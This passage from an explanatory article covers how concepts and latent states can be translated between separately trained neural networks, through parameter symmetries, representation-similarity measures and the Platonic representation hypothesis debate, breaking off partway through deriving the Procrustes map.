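# Translating learned concepts between separately trained neural networks

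## Latent spaces, concepts and what it means to transmit one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Two networks trained separately on the same examples can become equally good at a task but represent what they have learned in forms that do not match. Transferring part of that learning from one to the other therefore requires a translation between their internal states. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, wants to reuse existing networks together without having to train them jointly. The 2022 post *Translating between Latent Spaces*, from a research sprint at the AI-safety training programme SERI MATS, is instead motivated by interpretability, the effort to work out what goes on inside a network. The hope was that identifying simple concepts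 in simple models would help with identifying harder concepts in bigger ones.

### Hidden states, latent spaces and concepts

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is the unit that computes one number in the list. The first list encodes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last encodes the answer. Every list in between is called a hidden state, or activation. Language models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one hidden state per token at each layer.

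Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers specify a point in a 512-dimensional space, where distances and angles follow the same formulas. A layer's latent space is the space in which its hidden states lie. Training tends to place inputs close together in this space when the task calls for treating them alike, so an input's position carries meaning.

In this line of work, a concept is a distinction that a network draws among its inputs. Sometimes a concept is a direction. For example, the state moves one way as the shoe in a picture gets taller and the opposite way as it gets lower. Researchers read such a concept by multiplying each number in the state $z$ by the matching number in a vector $w$ that points along the direction, then adding the products to get $w \cdot z$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the state should then make the network's output express the concept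 more strongly. Researchers call a vector used this way a steering vector.

Other concepts appear as clusters. The 2022 post includes plots from two networks that compress each picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, to two numbers. The shoes form their own cluster in both plots, at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other.

Most generally, a concept can be described by a function that takes a hidden state and returns the concept's value. Directions and clusters correspond to simple functions, but some concepts need complicated ones. Researchers usually find the function by training a small model, called a probe, to predict a known label from the hidden states.

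### Why separate training scrambles the coordinates

Maiorca illustrates the mismatch with two image classifiers. One represents "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. The third number in one list is unrelated to the third in the other. The mismatch arises largely because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and chance events in training, above all the random starting weights, determine which setting a network ends up with.

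Reordering neurons is the easiest case. Swapping the neurons in a two-neuron layer turns the state (3, 7) into (7, 3). If the next layer's weights are swapped to match, every later number stays the same. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the rule for a layer of any size. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders a list, the rule replaces the layer's weights $W_\ell$ with $P W_\ell$, its constant offsets $b_\ell$ with $P b_\ell$, and the next layer's weights $W_{\ell+1}$ with $W_{\ell+1} P^\top$, which undoes the reordering. This works because the function between the layers acts on each number separately. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

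Stretching works in much the same way. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles the neuron's coordinate without changing the network's output.

Rotation takes more care, because it mixes coordinates, and a function that acts on each number separately will generally give a different result after mixing. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, nonetheless have a place where rotation is free. A running state, the residual stream, passes through the whole network; each block reads from it through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. The only other thing that happens to the stream itself is normalisation, which in its simplest version (RMSNorm) divides the state by its length. Rotating a list of numbers does not change its length, so rotating, normalising and rotating back gives the same result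 as normalising alone:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)$$

Here $X$ holds the states, one per row, and $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that applying $Q$ to the entire stream therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, provided the weights that write to the stream and read from it are adjusted to match. They used this to shrink language models by choosing $Q$ so that some coordinates hardly mattered and then deleting those coordinates.

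The amount of freedom depends on the component. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort the possible transformations into four nested classes. The narrowest contains only reorderings. Next come sparse weighted mixtures, which ReLU permits, then rotations and reflections. The widest contains all invertible linear maps, including shears and uneven stretches. It applies inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. There, only the product of two weight matrices affects the result, so inserting a map into the first matrix and its inverse into the second leaves the result unchanged.

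Training seems to arrive at an arbitrary one of these equivalents. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained the same autoencoder on handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs the input from that layer's output. Here the narrow layer held two numbers, so each digit became a point on a plane. The coordinates changed from run to run, but the distances between points stayed about the same, as if the points had been rotated or reflected.

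McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for the same thing in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 numbers per hidden state. He used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A dictionary learned on one copy reconstructed the later-layer states of another worse than always guessing their average would. After one fitted rotation, it recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variation. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. But even after rotation, the activity of individual features in two copies correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.44 on average.

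There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a rotation alone to align two networks' latent spaces. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that in networks with one hidden layer, features can be added, duplicated or rescaled without changing the function the network computes. For example, duplicating a neuron and halving both copies' outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but differences in that feature now count twice in every squared distance between hidden states. They used such changes to build networks that compute identical functions but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among inputs. Identical behaviour therefore does not guarantee matching geometry, and where the geometry does match, something in training must have favoured it. How closely it matches in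 practice is disputed. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller question the claim that distances are preserved between training runs.

### Blue velocity in a ten-cell world

*Translating between Latent Spaces* has a toy example small enough to work by hand. The world is a row of ten cells. One red circle moves one cell to the right at each step and jumps back to the left end after reaching the right end. Two adjacent blue circles move together, one cell per step, and reverse when they reach an edge. A cell that contains both colours shows only blue.

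Two models track this world. Both are Bayes nets, that is, lists of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, and the authors wrote them by hand, so nothing about them is mysterious. The object-centred model keeps three latent variables: the position of the blue pair, the position of the red circle, and the blue velocity, which is +1 for right and −1 for left. The cell-centred model keeps no objects at all. It gives each of the ten cells a code:

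| Code | What the cell contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | red |
| 2 | blue moving left |
| 3 | red, and blue moving left |
| 4 | blue moving right |
| 5 | red, and blue moving right |

Suppose the cells are numbered from 0, red is in cell 2, and the blue pair is in cells 4 and 5, moving right. If the pair's position is that of its left-hand circle, the object-centred state is (4, 2, +1). The cell-centred state is (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

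Blue velocity is easy to read in the first model, where it is simply the last coordinate:

$$f_1(a, b, c) = c$$

In the second it has no coordinate of its own, and the reading function has to look across all the cells:

$$f_2(z) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if any coordinate of } z \text{ is 4 or 5} \\ -1 & \text{if any coordinate of } z \text{ is 2 or 3} \end{cases}$$

The two cases never conflict, because the blue circles always move the same way. Someone who did not know $f_2$ could learn it from data. They would generate sequences of frames, run both models on each sequence, label every cell-centred state with the velocity that $f_1$ gives for the corresponding object-centred state, and train a decision tree or a small network on the labelled states. This is probing, except that the labels come from another model instead of from a person. The sequences are paired examples, meaning inputs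 shown to both models so that their states can be matched. The object-centred model is the sender and the cell-centred model is the receiver.

The method covers only what the post calls latent concepts, things that vary from one observation to the next. A rule such as "red always moves right" never varies, and a model holds it in its fixed weights rather than in any single latent state.

For the general case the authors write $O$ for the set of possible observations, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ for the functions by which the two models turn an observation into a latent state. An observation has to be a sequence of frames, since a single frame usually does not show which way the blue circles are going. Given a function $c_1$ that reads the concept in the first space, the task is to find a $c_2$ for the second such that

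$$c_1(l_1(o)) = c_2(l_2(o)) \quad \text{for every } o \in O.$$

Such a $c_2$ exists if $l_2$ is invertible, so that the observation can be recovered from the latent state it produced. In that case, we can define $c_2(z) = c_1(l_1(l_2^{-1}(z)))$. This function turns the state back into the observation, runs the first model on it, and applies $c_1$ to the resulting latent state. Setting $z = l_2(o)$ gives the condition.

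The post calls the assumption strong, since it requires that the second model discard nothing, so that no two observations share a latent state. It considers this reasonable for a deterministic world that the model has learned perfectly. The ten cells qualify because their rules are reversible, so the present state determines any given number of past frames. A classifier that ignores the wallpaper behind the cat violates the assumption, because images that differ only in the wallpaper can share a latent state. The argument needs less than full invertibility, since $c_2$ exists as long as $l_2$ gives different latent states to observations for which the concept has different values. A model that had lost track of the red circle could therefore still represent blue velocity. Even this weaker condition can fail when a better model sends a concept to a worse one, and the post leaves that case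 open.

Language models almost always satisfy the strong version. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with random starting weights, after any finite amount of ordinary training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final hidden state. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Given the hidden states at every position, their algorithm recovers the text by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the state matches. Although there is only one right answer, finding it efficiently is hard, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out.

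This repairs the proof but also shows how weak its conclusion is. If a state determines the whole input, then every concept that can be computed from the input is also a function of the state, including concepts the network never uses. Even a "model" that merely copied its input would meet this condition. It therefore matters less that $c_2$ exists than how simple it is and how many examples it takes to learn. The post suggests that the number of examples depends on how similar the two models' abstractions are, and lists this as a question for further work.

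Wentworth, who mentored the sprint, later looked for a guarantee that does not depend on invertibility. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of an observation but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between the two parts. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when either part alone determines hers. Temperature is their standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium are independent given the temperature, and either chunk reveals it. Blue velocity at a given moment meets the second condition, because either a pair of early frames or a pair of late ones determines it. By one of their theorems, any latent that accounts for the dependence between early and late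 frames must therefore determine blue velocity. Their results tolerate small errors in these conditions but assume that the agents' predictions agree.

### The shoe-height trial

The post also reports less tidy results from real networks, a smaller and a larger variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. In each, an encoder maps an image to a point in latent space, and a decoder maps points back to images. Both had 20 latent dimensions available, but the smaller usually used 5 and the larger usually used 10.

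The candidate direction for shoe height was the difference between the encodings of two images. The first was a picture of a shoe with its pixels rounded to pure black or white so that texture would not interfere, and the second was the same image with two white pixels added on top. In the smaller model, moving along this direction and decoding the results gave shoes that grew taller, and the same vector roughly worked from the encoding of an ordinary shoe. In the larger model, the shoes grew taller and also brighter.

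They then tried to separate the two concepts. They found a vector for brightness and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes the part of one vector that lies along another, leaving the two at right angles. Moving along the brightness vector still made the shoe taller. There was no strong reason to expect the procedure to work, since nothing in the training forces the directions for height and brightness to be at right angles. The added pixels were also white, so making the shoe taller made the picture slightly brighter. A reader suggested mixing the two vectors in varying proportions until the unwanted change cancelled, but the post does not report any attempt to do this.

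The evidence is thin because it consists of a few images judged by eye. Running the same pair of pictures through each autoencoder produced a usable direction in one and a muddled direction in the other, but no vector was carried from one autoencoder to the other.

### Three achievements under one name

"Transmitting a concept" can mean at least three things, and success at one of them does not bring the others with it.

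The most modest form of transmission is finding a concept that the receiver already has. For example, learning $f_2$ lets someone read blue velocity in the cell-centred model without changing the model.

Driving the receiver with a translated state goes further, because the receiver then computes with a state it did not produce. In the ten-cell world, a translator (a map from points of the sender's latent space to points of the receiver's) would turn (4, 2, +1) into (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0). The cell-centred model would then apply its own rules, arrive at (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0), and predict the next frame without any observation of its own. With trained networks, researchers have to fit the translator, usually from paired examples. In the standard experiment, called stitching, they join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a translator and check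 whether the hybrid still does the task. Moschella and colleagues trace trainable stitching layers to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a variant that uses a small trained adapter to feed one language model's last-layer states into another's input, where a written message would otherwise go.

Giving the receiver a concept it lacked is harder. A cell-centred model might have only three codes per cell: empty, blue moving left and blue moving right. Its ten numbers then cannot represent the position of the red circle. A translator can only choose among states the receiver can represent, so it loses red's position however good it is. The receiver needs new codes for its cells and a new rule for moving red. For neural networks, the usual way to make such changes is distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce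 the outputs or hidden states of a teacher network.

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides research on matching representations, in brains as well as machines, differently, into measuring how similar two systems are, bridging them through a shared space, and increasing their similarity by changing one of them. Finding and driving both rely on bridging, and distillation is a form of increasing. But a student can become more similar to its teacher by sharpening distinctions it already made, so greater similarity doesn't show that it has learned a new concept. To show that it has, an experimenter must establish that the concept was missing beforehand. This is difficult because the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a language model's state almost always contains the information in some form. "Missing" therefore has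 to mean something narrower, perhaps that no simple probe could read the concept or that the network's behaviour did not depend on it. Researchers disagree about which test to use.

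## Whether separately trained networks form matching spaces

A lookup table built from any finite set of paired examples can convert the sender's state for each input into the receiver's, but it cannot handle new inputs. A rotation or another simple map can handle them only if the two spaces arrange inputs in much the same way. Since 2024, researchers have debated how closely these arrangements match and whether the match improves as networks become more capable.

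### Two measures of similarity

The coordinates of two spaces do not correspond, so experimenters usually run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and compare how the inputs relate to one another within each space. If one network takes images and the other takes text, each "input" is a picture paired with its caption.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. Subtract the network's average state from every state, and let $\bar K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the results for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average. With $\bar L_{ij}$ for the other network,

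$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when one table of dot products is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when the two networks' states are uncorrelated.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores distant pairs. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A's space, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in network B's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

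$$\mathrm{mNN}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Unrelated spaces score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly changes neither measure.

Suppose two networks each place six pictures on a line:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | van | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

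CKA is 0.97 because the wide gap between animals and vehicles dominates the dot products. With $k = 2$ the neighbour score is 1, because every animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals, and likewise for the vehicles. With $k = 1$ it is 0, because every picture has a different nearest neighbour in A than in B. The cat's, for example, is the dog in A and the horse in B. Much of the dispute over real networks arises because the results depend on how fine the comparison is.

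### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave. Images and texts are like shadows of one world, and a network that learns from enough of them should recover something of that world.

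"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and a camera or a writer records each event one-to-one, with nothing lost. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell observations that occurred close together from observations drawn at random. The best such learner makes the dot product of two states equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the two events:

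$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur near each other more often than chance predicts. Because the recording is one-to-one, photographs of two events occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them do. A learner trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Two sets of states with identical tables can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

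The evidence from real networks was looser. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more benchmark tasks also had neighbourhoods more similar to one another's. To compare vision networks with language models, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through the vision networks and their captions through the language models, then reported the neighbour score at $k = 10$ for the best-matching pair of layers. The score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

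The scores reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference. They also reported that their first attempts, which used CKA, showed a very weak trend, and acknowledged that their argument does not cover observations that lose information. For example, no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" as the sentence does.

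### Correcting for size

Larger networks have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise a similarity score without any real similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) separated the two effects. For unrelated states, the CKA expected by chance grows with the ratio of the layer's width to the number of inputs, which reached 8 in the original set-up. Depth matters because researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair of layers, and searching more pairs raises the top score by chance.

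Their correction shuffles the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions, then repeats the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of them exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1.

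Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks increasingly shared neighbours without sharing the distances to them. Under the proposed replacement, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, networks converge only on which points are neighbours.

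The correction may have partly caused the loss of the CKA trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chance level of CKA is highest in layers that use many directions. Those layers can set the threshold even when the genuine match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the best-layer score changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing and a middle or final layer fixed in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Convergence of the overall layout is therefore unproven, but Gröger and colleagues have not refuted it.

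*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to show that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods. The study joined all the inputs in each space into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point, and counted the links that two networks shared. The count rose with capability even after calibration, though the effect was weaker when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. But a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score at $k = 1$.

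All these correlations describe how similarity changes from weaker to stronger models. Someone who wants to translate between two particular networks needs to know how similar those two are, and at what level of detail.

### Larger samples and finer distinctions

In a pool of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a query may not resemble it much. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to a million and then 15 million captioned images. They compared DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. At $k = 10$ the score fell from 0.135 on the original pool to 0.008 on the largest, and at $k = 1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools.

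In one example, a picture of a car and its caption are matched to different pictures in a large pool, though both matches are sensible. The vision network's closest match to the picture is a car in the same pose, while the language model's closest match to the caption describes the same model of car, regardless of pose.

When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to one per cent of the pool, the score stayed stable as the pool grew. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, since ten neighbours in a larger pool lie much closer to the query. This explains the fall, but not the contrast with same-kind pairs. A vision network and a language model match on broad categories but not on fine ordering, while two vision networks or two language models also match on much of the fine ordering.

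Longer captions close only part of the gap. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, agreement between vision and language networks stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA was 83 to 92 per cent of the level between two vision networks. A stricter measure, which ranks all pairwise distances in each space and correlates the rankings, was at 51 to 58 per cent.

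Whether better language models still align better with vision models depends on the captions used. Koepke and colleagues found that the original trend no longer held for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with several sets of captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* The correlation between neighbour score and results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Neighbour score did not correlate significantly with results on mathematical problem-solving.

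Herbst and colleagues also found that the shared part peaks in late layers, but never in the last one, and that about 100 dimensions capture most of it, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. With good captions, vision–language pairs scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. A translator between vision and language therefore has a fairly small common subspace to use, while one between two language models starts from a better match. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models agree strongly on overall layout but less on local neighbourhoods.

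None of these measurements tests whether the shared structure is that of reality itself, as the name "Platonic" suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately learned spaces share structure but rejects the further claim about reality as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores cannot establish what a state represents. A state that occurs for horses and for cows seen in the dark could stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark", and matching it with a similar state in another network does not show which. A translator needs only the shared structure, so it can work whichever view is right.

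### A theorem for joint-embedding networks

The original argument for convergence concerned an idealised contrastive learner. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved a result for a wider family, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The designer of a JEPA declares certain pairs of inputs, called positive pairs, to be views of the same thing, and training brings the network's states for the two inputs closer together. An extra term in the objective stops the network from giving every input the same state.

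The theorem assumes a finite set of world states $z$. Each kind of data $m$ renders a state as an observation $g_m(z)$, and no two states look alike. A probability distribution says which world states supply the two members of a positive pair. If this distribution is the same for every kind of data, and the training problem has only one best solution up to rotation, then every perfectly trained network $f_m$ satisfies

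$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

where $h$ is one embedding common to all of them and $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. To translate from network 1 to network 2, one applies $Q_2 Q_1^\top$.

The proof works because the training objective depends only on the states a network assigns and on which world states form pairs. Replacing pictures with sentences only renames the inputs, so training the image network and training the text network are the same minimisation problem, and by assumption its solutions differ only by rotation. Balestriero and LeCun proved that solutions are unique up to rotation for JEPAs whose objective forces the coordinates of the state to be uncorrelated and equally spread. For an embedding with $k$ dimensions, their proof also requires the $k$-th strongest pattern in the pairing to be stronger than the next by some gap $\delta$.

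Real image pairs and text pairs never match exactly. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the normalised tables of how often each two world states form a positive pair in the two kinds of data. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between matching states is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2 \rVert_F$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Here $\delta$ is the gap for the second kind of data. In 300 randomly generated small worlds the actual error never exceeded 18 per cent of the bound the paper proves, which is at least as tight as this one, so the guarantee is safe but loose.

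### Good views, bad views and next-token prediction

Two people's captions of the same photograph, used as a training pair, share the scene and little else. Two copies of one caption with different words masked also share its phrasing, which can't be recovered from the photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call the first kind of pair good views and the second bad views. They prove that a JEPA trained on bad views uses some embedding dimensions for phrasing whenever the masking preserves phrasing better than the least-preserved aspect of the scene that would otherwise fit in the embedding. No rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image network.

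Language models learn by predicting the next token, and this objective has the same two parts as a JEPA's. One part pulls the state of the text so far towards the vector for the next token, and the other keeps the states apart. The positive pair is the opening of a document and its continuation, which share the author's style and wording as well as the subject. By the same reasoning, a language model should use part of its space to represent style and align less well with vision. Balestriero and LeCun present this as a prediction to test, because the theorem on bad views does not strictly cover next-token prediction. The objective also determines the states only up to an invertible linear map, so a rotation alone may not map the states of one perfectly trained language model onto those of another.

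To test the prediction, they trained the same text network in different ways on five captions for each of 29,000 photographs, and compared each version with a separately trained image JEPA. The neighbour score was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction. Training the next-token model on two captions of the same photograph, one after the other, raised its score only to 0.043. Pairing captions in the training data was therefore not enough without an objective that pulls their states together.

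The larger experiments used texts attached to web images and measured alignment with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. A good-view network with 109 million parameters (weights) scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained on next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million, which gives the headline figure of 42 times fewer samples. That figure probably overstates the saving. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the saving in tokens was 14-fold, and nobody scored the next-token model earlier in its training, when it might already have reached 0.109.

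With 900 million samples of its own, the good-view network did better than every language model in the comparison:

| Text network | Training | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 109M parameters | good views | 0.184 |
| 109M parameters | next-token prediction, same texts | 0.111 |
| 109M parameters | bad views, same texts | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B parameters | next-token prediction, general text | 0.154 |
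| Llama 3, 70B parameters | next-token prediction, general text | 0.151 |

The controls on the same texts are stronger evidence than the comparison with Qwen and Llama, which were trained mostly on text that wasn't about pictures. Most of the web texts were captions written by a model that processes images with CLIP, a network trained on image–caption pairs, so some visual knowledge may have come from the data. The result also varies between runs. A fourth run with a different setting scored only 0.121, although the average of all four, 0.168, is still higher than the large models' scores.

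Ten neighbours among 1,024 is the coarse scale that Koepke and colleagues criticised, and the theorem implies much more than shared neighbours. A direct test is to fit one rotation on 30,000 image–caption pairs and use it to pick the right caption for a new photograph out of 1,000. The right caption ranked first 48 per cent of the time with the good-view network and 34 per cent with the next-token network trained on the same texts, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance and 100 per cent for a perfect match. The theorem's condition did not hold for the images, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views.

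A related captioning experiment suggests that the rotation is more than a convenient approximation. An unrestricted linear map fitted on the same pairs scored slightly higher than the rotation on photographs from the collection used for fitting, but a fifth lower on a different collection.

### What similarity promises a translator

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connected similarity with the success of stitching. Let $E_2$ be the receiver's own mean squared error on its task, and $E_{\mathrm{stitch}}$ the error of the stitched hybrid with the best linear translator. Let $A$ be the mean squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's states from the sender's. This is a form of misalignment closely related to CKA. Finally, let $\kappa$ be the most by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference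 between two states. Taking square roots, their bound becomes

$$\sqrt{E_{\mathrm{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{E_2} + \kappa\sqrt{A}$$

Suppose $E_2$ is 0.04 and $A$ is 0.01. If $\kappa$ is 2, the hybrid's error is at most 0.16. If $\kappa$ is 20, the upper limit rises to 4.84, which is too loose to be useful. Good alignment therefore guarantees a working hybrid only when the receiver's late layers do not greatly amplify small errors.

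A translator can score well over a whole dataset and still mistranslate a particular concept, especially one that accounts for little of the variation. In the earlier example with six pictures, the best linear translator from network A to network B leaves less than 3 per cent of the variation unexplained, but it maps A's dog to 1.1, while in B the horse is at 1 and the dog is at 3. A receiver could still use the translated states to tell animals from vehicles, but it would mistake the dog for a horse if it had to name the animal.

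The converse of the bound does not hold, as Insulla and colleagues note, and stitching can succeed between spaces with low similarity scores. If only a single linear layer follows the join, the hybrid's error depends only on how useful the sender's states are for the task, regardless of how the receiver's space is arranged. Stretching one feature also changes distances and lowers both similarity scores, but a linear translator can undo the stretch. A low score is therefore a poor reason to rule out translation.

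Even a perfect score on either measure does not show which rotation translates between two networks, because rotating a space changes neither its CKA nor its neighbours. The rotations McCann fitted looked random. In the ideal case of the joint-embedding theorem, $k$ paired examples are enough to fix the rotation between two $k$-dimensional spaces, provided the examples' states do not all lie in a smaller subspace. Networks that match only approximately need more pairs to average out the mismatch.

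## Fitting a translator from paired examples

Researchers usually find the map from one latent space to another by fitting it on paired examples. They disagree about how flexible this map should be, and this seems to be partly because they used different numbers of pairs.

### From shared inputs to a tested map

An experimenter first picks a layer in each network. The sender's layer must be late enough for its states to contain the information required for the task, and the receiver's layer determines how much of the receiver still runs on the translated state. Most of the experiments below use the output of a pretrained encoder, just before a classifier, or the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder.

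Both networks then process the same inputs. Two language models may cut the same sentence into different tokens, so the experimenter needs a rule for getting one state per sentence. Moschella and colleagues used the last-layer state of a special token that summarises the whole text.

The next step is to centre the states, as for CKA, by subtracting each network's average. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the centred sender and receiver states for input $i$. Every linear translator then has the form

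$$T(x) = \bar y + W(x - \bar x)$$

where $x$ is a new, uncentred sender state, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages, and $W$ is the matrix to fit. Some pairs stay out of the fit, and the averages must not use them either. The experimenter translates the sender's states for these held-out inputs and compares the results with the receiver's own states.

Similarity between translated states and the receiving model's own states needs to be judged against a baseline. Maiorca translated the states of Spanish, French and Japanese sentences into the space of an English model and got an average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two states) of 0.97 with the English model's own states. But the states of different English sentences in that space already had an average similarity of 0.93 to each other, so a translator that always returned their average direction would have scored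 about 0.96, the square root of 0.93. A stricter test measures how often a translated state is closer to the receiving model's state for the same sentence than to its state for any other held-out sentence.

### The Procrustes map

The Procrustes map restricts $W$ to a rotation or reflection $R$ multiplied by a single scale $s$. It minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - sRx_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2 - 2s\sum_i y_i\cdot(Rx_i) + s^2\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 .$$

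The last term doesn't contain $R$, because rotation leaves lengths unchanged. The best $R$ is therefore the one that makes the middle sum as large as possible. That sum depends on the data only through the cross-product matrix

$$M = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top ,$$

whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ adds up receiver coordinate $a$ times sender coordinate $b$ over all the pairs.

Every square matrix factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections, and $\Sigma$ only stretches the axes, by non-negative amounts $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ Substituting this into the middle sum gives

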